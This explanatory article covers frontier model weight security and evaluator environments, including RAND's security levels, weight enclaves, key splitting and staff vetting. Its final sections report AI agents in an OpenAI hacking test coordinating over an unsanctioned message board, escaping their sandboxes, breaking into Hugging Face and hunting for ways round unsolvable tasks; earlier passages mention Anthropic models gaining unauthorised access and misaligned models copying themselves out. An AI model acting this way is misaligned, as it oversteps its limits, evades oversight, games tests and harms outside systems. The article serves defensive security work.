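# Securing frontier model weights and AI evaluation environments: hardware provenance, short-lived credentials and attributable logs

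## What is protected, and against whom

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Weight security is the branch of information security that tries to prevent unauthorised copying of weights. It deals mostly with frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the machines that store and run them. It also covers evaluator environments, which are the machines, accounts, test material and records that a developer or outside body uses to test a model. An outside tester may never have access to the weight file, but a test can let a capable model reach real networks. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

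### What a thief gets

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. The study singles out the weights because they embody the data, algorithms and great deal of computing power that go into training. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would have to pay for all of that again to train an equal model, while someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and hardware to run it. An attacker may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

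A thief who takes the weights also leaves many of the safeguards behind, because the classifiers that screen requests and answers are separate programs running on the developer's servers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on a document Anthropic published that month. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, after tests showed a large increase in its hacking ability. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's as well, without the classifiers that restrict Fable 5.

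A developer can cut off stolen access to a model, but not to a copied file of its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to several Anthropic models, one of them for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. A thief who has copied the weights can run them on other machines, duplicate them easily, and has no reason to respond to the developer. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

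A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. RAND assumed that frontier models reach terabytes and will grow, and that their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that, by contrast, a person can pass on some research ideas in a brief conversation. Size alone is still a weak defence for weights, because an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer one terabyte (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

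### Loading one terabyte into an enclave

A developer loads the weight file from storage onto accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The accelerators are in a weight enclave, an isolated network segment in one facility that holds the weights and the machines with direct access to them. Someone could copy or replace the file as it moves from disk to chip. The defences against this combine a few tools from cryptography and chip design.

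Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without the decryption key. If the developer encrypts the weights file before storing it, a thief who takes the disk gets a terabyte of unreadable data. But the developer must then also protect the key, which is typically 32 bytes long and far easier to carry away than the file. Careful operators therefore keep their most important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not release them. The module can hold a master key that encrypts the file's key, and decrypt the file's key only for approved machines.

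A hash helps show that the right file arrived, which encryption alone does not do. It is a short value that a program computes from a file of any length, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the approved weights, the enclave can compute the hash of the file it receives and compare the two. An attacker who swaps the file might also swap the published hash, so the developer adds a digital signature. The developer makes the signature with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

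The checker then has to know that the public key belongs to the developer. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that ties a public key to a name. If the authority makes a mistake, or an attacker steals its signing key, a false certificate will pass every check.

Checks on a system have to end at a component that everyone assumes behaves correctly. This component is the root of trust, and trust in the rest of the system derives from it. In a server or accelerator, it is typically a small circuit with its own secret key that checks the first software to start. Many processors and some accelerators can also set up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that keeps code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. The hardware can prove its state to outsiders through attestation, in which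 it signs a statement of its identity and of the firmware and software it has started.

Put together, the loading of the file goes like this:

1. Each accelerator starts, and its root of trust hashes the firmware before letting it run.
2. The accelerator sends an attestation to the service that guards the file's key.
3. The service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the hashes against a list of software that the developer has approved.
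4. If everything matches, the hardware security module unlocks the file's key and encrypts it again, so that only the accelerator's TEE can open it.
5. The storage system sends the encrypted terabyte across the network and through the host computer.
6. The TEE checks the developer's signature, decrypts the file and places the weights in the accelerator's memory.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the highest grade of protection, calls for data to stay encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator. This is closer to a goal than to common practice, and the draft identifies gaps in current commercial chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for instance, depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

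A further caveat is that signatures and key exchange rely on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called new discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Officials have not disclosed what was discovered or by which companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA worries that adversaries will collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. For weights, that danger probably fades as a model ages. A forged signature would be worse,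 since it could get a hostile machine or program through step 3 on the day of the forgery.

### Attackers and levels

Whether these defences are good enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted these attack vectors into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
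- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as planting code in machine-learning software
- difficult forms of access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

Most of the attack vectors have been used somewhere. RAND defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), by the resources they can put into a single operation. It matched each class to a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should probably thwart it.

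| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
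| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders fit awkwardly into the third row. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment.

The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each type of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the machine-learning software scores 1 for amateurs and 5 for top-priority state operations. In RAND's announcement of the study, these scores became a chance below 20 percent and a chance above 80 percent. Using exposed credentials scores 3 even for amateurs. Breaking the physical protection of a chip or security module scores 1 for everyone up to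 crime syndicates, and only 3 for the strongest states. On these estimates, most attackers would go after a password or token well before they tried to break into a chip.

The scores, though, are rounded expert opinion and were not measured in trials. They apply to an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other attacks. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. RAND also warned that most state operations its interviewees knew of had never become public, so a list based on public cases probably understates the danger.

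The levels are cumulative. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers and stores encryption keys in a key management system. SL3 adds approval by several people for sensitive access, a programme against insider threats, and two independent layers of security. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave and hardware protection for the monitoring logs. RAND explicitly offered the levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime, so a statement that a company "is at level 3" is an assessor's judgement, and another assessor could disagree.

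The scale nonetheless remains in use. RAND has since extended it to research ideas and, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, designed purpose-built SL5 facilities. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic names SL4 in the industry-wide recommendations that accompany its own safety policy.

The most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft uses RAND's OC5 as its adversary, which means about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Its main scenario is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or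 sabotage. The draft therefore covers research software, training inputs and model outputs as well as the weights, and all of these have to stay secret, intact and available.

The draft also includes an attacker that RAND's five classes do not name, a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) or a compromised one that might sabotage research or copy itself out. It treats this as a distinct form of insider threat. The comparison is apt because an AI agent working inside a company's network has valid credentials, much as an employee does. The first version contains no measures specifically against misaligned models, but according to the draft, defences against states are expected to provide much of the same protection.

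### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report and received no immediate reply from either company, according to its text in Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House National Security Council and has since examined how the two companies protect their models, told the Financial Times that both were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Gupta's article includes no response from OpenAI.

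Anthropic had already conceded much of the substance in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so the anonymous sourcing is less of a concern than it would normally be. According to the practitioner's commentary, the company designed its current protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and placed sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws outside their scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

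Excluding insiders affects the grade because RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) is supposed to stop them. How far Anthropic falls short depends on what it means by "sophisticated". If the term includes a senior researcher with a grudge, then by its own description the company does not fully meet SL3, which is roughly what Rosen said.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It attached caveats to six of the ten, but redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six controls they applied to. For OpenAI, outsiders have only the newspaper report and Rosen's assessment.

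If the reported level of SL3 is about right, the exposure extends beyond rare billion-dollar operations to OC4 operations, which SL3 is not enough to stop. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. Anthropic, at least, has been willing to accept some delay for security work. On 30 November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

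### The controls

No single measure covers all nine of RAND's categories. Each of the main controls addresses a different failure in loading that one-terabyte file or in testing the model afterwards. In the table, provenance means verifiable evidence of where a component was made, who made it and who has handled it since, and revocation means invalidating a credential or device before it expires.

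| Control | Failure it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Isolation and access control around the enclave | An intruder or employee reaches the weights and sends them out |
| Isolation of evaluator environments | A model under test reaches outside systems, or confidential test material leaks |
| A specified trust chain (the ordered list of parties, keys and checks behind each release of a key) | The key goes to a machine that nobody properly checked |
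| Provenance of the chips that hold keys | Someone alters or swaps a chip before it reaches the data centre |
| Protection of the links the weights travel over | Someone taps or changes the file between storage and accelerator |
| Short credential lifetimes | A stolen token or key goes on working for months |
| Tested revocation | Some machine still accepts a credential or device that the developer has cancelled |
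| Attributable logs | Nobody can establish who acted, or the culprit edits the record |

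## Weight enclaves: isolation, access control and endpoints

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues put the machines that may access the weights in weight enclaves, which are air-gapped subnetworks for "covered models", meaning frontier models that have passed a capability threshold set by each company. The enclave contains everything that has to read the weights: training, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), inference (running the model to get answers) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model). The enclave sits inside a larger SL5 network, where the rest of the research happens.

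"Air-gapped" usually means that a network has no link to any other. The outer SL5 network roughly fits this definition, since it has no connection to the internet or to anyone else's network, although it can join several of the company's own sites. The enclave fits less well because it has a guarded link to the outer network. Engineers need this link to send in code, and researchers need it to send requests to the model and receive answers. A hardware cap on outgoing data should make the link too slow for stealing the weights.

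People can easily confuse a weight enclave with three older ideas:

| Term | What it separates | Relation to a weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Processor enclave, or TEE | One area of a chip from the rest of the machine | Each accelerator in a weight enclave should have similar protection |
| Air-gapped network | A network from all other networks | The outer SL5 network is one, and the weight enclave sits inside it |
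| Secure government facility (in the US, a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF) | A room or building from intruders and eavesdroppers | The draft borrows its building rules for the rooms that house the SL5 network |

Some of the confusion arises because "enclave" can mean either an isolated network or a protected area of a processor, which is how Anthropic uses it in a white paper on confidential inference. A company that wants SL5 needs both. The network boundary limits what leaves, including weights that an approved program tries to send out of a processor enclave. The processor enclave protects the weights from someone inside the network who can read a server's memory.

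### Zones and enclave rules

Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from US intelligence directives. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information but can be in the same building.

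The company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a Red Zone meets the rules. The paper lists this arrangement as an open question because self-certification may give much less assurance than government accreditation. An officer who reports to company management would have to be willing to fail the company's own building, perhaps when a training run is waiting to start there.

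Under these rules, the one-terabyte weight file stays in the building while it loads, because its storage and the accelerators are both in the enclave. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and two enclaves may not have a direct network connection. To put the model in a second facility, staff have to carry it there on encrypted drives, since a terabyte should far exceed the cap on outgoing data. The rules do not yet specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

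The rules for software are stricter still. Machines in a weight enclave run only programs on an approved list. To be listed, a program has to pass tests suited to an attacker with a state's resources, and the company has to sign it cryptographically. Many AI researchers write and run code interactively for much of the day, but nobody may do this inside the enclave, because they could write a few lines that copy the weights and run them before anyone else had read them.

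Experiments that AI models write and run go in the outer network, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Code there can run without full human review. If an experiment causes harm, whether by accident or because the model intended it, the damage should stay on a machine that does not hold the weights.

### Who gets access

Most access policies start from least privilege, which means each person and program gets only the access its job requires. ETSI, a European standards body, includes this principle in a specification for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The specification also prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have nearly unlimited control of a machine, so an attacker who steals an administrator's password cannot use it to log in to a server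 as root remotely. RAND (2024) urged companies to gather all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to use the weights.

Least privilege is harder to apply in a rented data centre, where the operator's staff also have some access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on AI data centre security in 2026. It treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but focuses more on the operators' duties, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though NIST's earlier publications have often ended up in government contracts.

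Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for staff (SenL-1 to SenL-5), a private version of government security clearances. Everyone would fill in a background disclosure form modelled on the US government's, and obligations would increase with access.

| Level | Access and screening | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline company access; new screening every 18 months | Non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
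| SenL-2 | More sensitive access than SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive access than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with referees | Also accepts dual authorisation and gives notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Weight custodian; interviews, and new screening every 13 months | Also follows custodian rules and accepts limits on later employment |

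Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-4 engineer or a supplier's technician needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.

The vetting is probably the weakest part of this scheme. The authors concede that a private company can learn only a limited amount about its staff, and do not know whether that is enough for SL5 without government help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor people. But Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk given that May, that the US government's clearance process is too slow for AI companies, and that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens and may be impossible to replace.

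Since vetting will miss some people, the draft adds dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before a system carries it out. If the action involves the weights, at least one of them has to be a SenL-5 custodian. Each company decides which other actions need two approvals, with emphasis on those involving the keys that protect the weights. A company can enforce the rule with approval software or by splitting a key cryptographically. Approval software is easier to run, but whoever controls it may be able to fake an approval. One part of a split key is unusable by itself, whether its holder tries to misuse it or someone steals it.

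### Splitting a key among five people

Shamir's secret sharing is a common method, though Thiergart and colleagues do not prescribe one. For example, to let any three of five custodians rebuild the master key that protects the terabyte file, the method uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola, because many parabolas pass through the same two points.

Let the key be 42 (a real one would be a 32-byte number). The software picks two random numbers, here 15 and 7, and builds this formula:

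f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x<sup>2</sup> (mod 97)

"Mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97, a prime number larger than the key. The key is the formula's value at x = 0. Each custodian receives the formula's value at a different point, and the software then deletes the key and the two random numbers.

| Custodian (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, f(x) | 64 | 3 | 53 | 20 | 1 |

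If custodians 1, 3 and 4 combine their shares, they can compute f(0) = 2f(1) − 2f(3) + f(4), which is 128 − 106 + 20 = 42. Any other three custodians can recover the same value with different multipliers. Custodians 1, 2 and 3, for example, compute 3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 53 = 236, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

Custodians 1 and 3 on their own learn nothing about the key. They can work out that it equals 22 plus custodian 4's share, but that share could be anything from 0 to 96. Each possibility gives a different key, so all 97 keys remain equally likely.

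The method treats all shares alike, regardless of the holder's seniority. If the company wants every group of three to include a SenL-5 custodian, it can give at most two of the five shares to people below that level. The company also has to protect the key when it is reconstructed. Custodians should enter their shares directly into a hardware security module, since an attacker who controlled an ordinary server could steal the key there without corrupting anyone.

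### The odds of collusion

Suppose each custodian independently has a 2 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that both members of a given pair are corrupt is then 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent. If any two members of a larger group are enough, the chance of a corrupt pair is higher because there are more possible pairs. A company also needs to reach its custodians when something goes wrong, so the table uses a 90 percent chance that each is available at short notice. The 2 and 90 percent figures are illustrative.

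| Who can release the key | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 2% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 81% |
| Any two of five | 0.38% | 99.95% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 99.1% |

Requiring three of five custodians makes the key both easier to reach and harder to steal than requiring two of two. The key remains available when two custodians are absent, and a thief must compromise three custodians instead of two.

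Assuming that custodians are compromised independently is optimistic, though. They may share an employer they resent, a recruiter who checked none of them properly, or a home country whose government can threaten their families. They probably also use the same login software. If there is a 0.5 percent chance that one such cause compromises all five, the chance of theft is at least 0.5 percent, more than 60 times the figure in the table. Requiring a fourth custodian would barely reduce it. Choosing custodians from different teams and giving them different equipment would probably help more.

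In the catalogue of controls on which Thiergart and colleagues based their draft, NIST suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation gives two partners less time to agree to collude. But a corrupt custodian who works with everyone in turn will eventually work with any other corrupt custodian, so rotation helps mainly to stop one custodian from corrupting another.

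### The machines people log in from

An attacker may find it easier to take over a custodian's computer than to corrupt the custodian. Endpoints (laptops, workstations and terminals) tend to be more exposed than servers because people read email and open documents on them. The SL5 draft has no rules on administrators' machines or login keys, because it covers measures that take years to prepare, and companies are expected to adopt many others from existing government standards.

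The usual advice is to give administrators a separate computer for privileged work, with no email or web browsing. A hardware login key, a small device that contains a private key, replaces typed codes. The server sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the site that asked. A fake login page has a different address, so the real server rejects any signature the page collects. The main reason for keeping the computer separate is that the device does not help once malware is on the computer, because the malware can wait for the administrator to log in and then use the open session.

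A software allow-list makes it harder for malware to run. It can identify a program by its hash, which blocks any altered version, or by its maker's signature, which allows updates but also anything signed with a stolen key. Some approved programs can also run unapproved scripts. In text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST suggests that companies can extend the list to scripts, drivers and software libraries.

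The draft bans phones, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from a Red Zone. All equipment has to use cables, and the company has to remove or disable any wireless parts, so a login key that works over Bluetooth would presumably be banned too. Racks that process covered models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The draft requires this shielding because states can extract information from the signals that electronics give off, and because an advanced AI model might be able to vary those signals to communicate secretly.

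### What companies have deployed

In May 2024, RAND reported that none of its priority measures, including keeping fewer copies of weights and giving fewer people access to them, was widely used. A year later, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected that to become rarer. Frontier companies do not publish their security levels, but she guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some much further behind.

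Anthropic has since disclosed more in its August 2026 risk report, which lists two-person approval for access to weights. The company redacted the caveats for some controls, possibly including this one.

That same month, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible ways to steal weights. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months, or between February and August 2027 if it started at publication. This timetable may be optimistic. RAND had also judged its 2024 priorities feasible within a year, yet in December 2026 the Financial Times still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

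The full weight enclave is further off. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5, and that on the present path AI will probably automate much of AI research before companies reach it. The team behind the draft is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, according to a profile of one member by MATS, a research training programme. The draft acknowledges OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but states that this does not imply endorsement.

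### Three hard cases

An interpretability researcher often wants raw activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability work inside the enclave, so the researcher writes an analysis program outside, waits for it to be tested and signed, and receives a summary of the results. Copying the activations out would soon exceed the cap on outgoing data. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, one token yields about 3.3 megabytes, and a million tokens yield 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the weight file.

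As the authors acknowledge, the cap works only if the weights are much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave. Here the output is larger than the weights. Activations are also sensitive because much of a model consists of multiplications by tables of weights, and anyone who has enough inputs and outputs of one such table can solve for its contents. A machine that only stores activations should therefore be inside the enclave, although a literal reading of the definition could exclude it because it has no direct access to weights.

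An AI agent is a more awkward case because its weights are in the enclave while its experiments run in the outer network. If it writes a faster training program that has to handle the weights directly, that program needs the same testing and signing as a person's code. Human reviewers may not keep up with the amount of code an agent can write, so a company might let another AI model do part of the review. The draft warns that attackers can write code designed to fool such reviewers. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent, a flaw or hidden aim in one is probably in the other too.

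Carefully reviewing each program may not be enough, because someone could combine several harmless operations to send the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. One possible remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge operations into larger units and check that these leak nothing, alone or in combination.

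NIST tells organisations using dual authorisation to consider the risk of waiting for a second approver when public safety needs an immediate response, but the draft does not specify an emergency procedure. A sensible rule would let one person stop a model, cut a link or suspend an account, since a mistake would cause delay but expose nothing. Releasing a key or moving the weights would still require the full number of custodians.

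Some emergencies also require the custodians, such as a flood that forces staff to move the drives. If any three of five custodians are enough, there is a 0.9 percent chance that too few are available, under the table's assumptions. A company could keep an emergency key that one person can use, but a thief would then need only that key and a convincing alarm. It is probably better to accept that the weights may occasionally be unavailable for some hours, and to keep an encrypted copy in a second enclave.

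### What the design costs research

Someone who writes and tests code all day could reasonably object that these rules would halt research. Thiergart herself argued that the extreme compartmentalisation of US intelligence programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers would not move to the desert to live beside a data centre. She did not know whether inference could continue under SL5.

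The draft she and her colleagues published ten months later addresses much of this by dividing the work between two zones. The strictest software rules apply only where code touches the weights of covered models. In the outer network, people can try ideas quickly, AI models can run their own experiments, and less dangerous models can operate without an enclave. This network can also extend to offices in cities such as San Francisco, so engineers do not have to move.

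RAND has described a stricter alternative, a data centre for inference only, with fixed software and links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks companies could build one today with proven technology. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them less suitable for general use. The design suits a finished model better than one researchers are still changing.

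The two-zone design is still burdensome, because the outer network is much more restrictive than an ordinary office network. A city office on it has to be a Red Zone, where phones and video calls are banned and people can work without an escort only if two SenL-5 holders are present. Nobody can look something up on the internet from a machine on the network. Data from outside has to wait in a separate staging area while software screens it, and a person has to review at least a sample of what the software flags. This screening would delay researchers, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

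Weight enclaves also make training harder. Companies may want to spread one training run across several data centres, but enclaves in different buildings cannot exchange data over a network. The authors speculatively suggest that staff could carry updates between sites on drives once a day, but concede that such training may be infeasible. Protecting research ideas as well as weights adds further limits, and at the higher levels RAND expects "substantial restrictions on ordinary research practices".

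The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare the buildings and hardware early, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to accept all of this now. This postpones most of the disruption and much of the competitive disadvantage, though companies still have to pay for construction early. It also leaves their current models less protected in the meantime, and an enclave opened later cannot recover weights that have already been copied.

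## Evaluator environments: testing without leaks or escapes

A weight enclave has to keep a file in. An evaluator environment, where a developer or an outside body tests a model, also has to contain whatever the model does during the test. It needs to protect:

- access to the model, often with some of its safeguards off
- the integrity of the test, which depends on the tasks, the answer keys, the scorer (the program that marks the result) and the records
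- outside systems that the model might reach

The 2026 incidents came from tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In a typical hacking test, an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The model runs on the accelerators that hold the one-terabyte weight file, and it produces text that includes commands. A separate program passes each command to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that runs it and returns the output. At the end, the scorer checks the flag.

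The weights never have to enter the sandbox, so an intruder there would not find them. But if the sandbox has a gap, the agent can act on other people's computers.

### Why enclave rules do not carry over

Machines in a weight enclave run only programs that the company has tested and signed, but an agent under test writes new commands at every step, and nobody can approve them all in advance without ending the test.

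The cap on outgoing data does not help much either. A link limited to 10 kilobits per second would take about 25 years to send the one-terabyte file, but less than a second to send a one-kilobyte request to somebody else's server, and a few such requests may be enough for an attack.

Alarms are harder to interpret as well. Inside an enclave, an attempt to break into a machine is a sign of an intruder, but in a hacking test the model has been told to try. Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for their developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that existing monitoring tools flag most of the actions a model is supposed to take. The company typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read transcripts or to vet staff as thoroughly as an enclave would require.

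Testers also want realistic conditions. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. For the same reason, testers often switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. A capable model then runs with fewer restraints than the public version, usually in an environment less isolated than the enclave.

### Depths of access

How much protection a test needs depends on what the evaluator can do with the model.

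| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What a leak would expose | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model behaves for customers | An account that the developer can close | Ordinary account security and usage limits |
| Fewer safeguards | What the model can do when filters do not stop it | An unfiltered model, until the developer cuts off access | Named users, short-lived keys, isolated sandboxes, live monitoring |
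| Fine-tuning | Whether further training removes safe behaviour or brings out hidden abilities | An altered model that may refuse nothing | Altered weights stay in the enclave, and the developer deletes them after the test |
| Weights on the developer's premises | How the model's internal computations work | The weights themselves | Full enclave rules, including dual authorisation |

"Fewer safeguards" can mean different things. In the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. The company sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. Fine-tuning goes further because it lets the evaluator change the model, as a thief with the weights could.

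An investigator may need extensive access to records without needing access to the weights. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those records are also sensitive, because they can reveal training methods, and the transcripts of a hacking test may contain working attacks and stolen passwords.

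### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The internal model drove most of the attack.

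Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after its own alarms went off. It found the connection the next day and made it public on 21 July.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

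Isolation is harder at this scale. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around some control, and 1,200 agents try independently, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they share a message board, the rest can then use what it found. A sandbox therefore has to separate agents from each other as well as from the internet.

OpenAI's setup failed on all four of the controls that matter most here, including isolation, credentials and monitoring. The sandboxes shared an internal service for software packages, which had its own route to the internet and previously unknown flaws. Many tests used the same credential for that service, and the agents also found and used Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down before acting), but did not run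 them on these tests.

The failure of responsibility is perhaps the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI had several chances to stop testing. In late May an internal team noticed the use of a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over the package service with administrator rights. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was, and by 8 July the agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

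OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of attack.

### A test that agents could cheat

The incident also showed how a badly built test can create a security problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task in the intended way kept looking for other ways.

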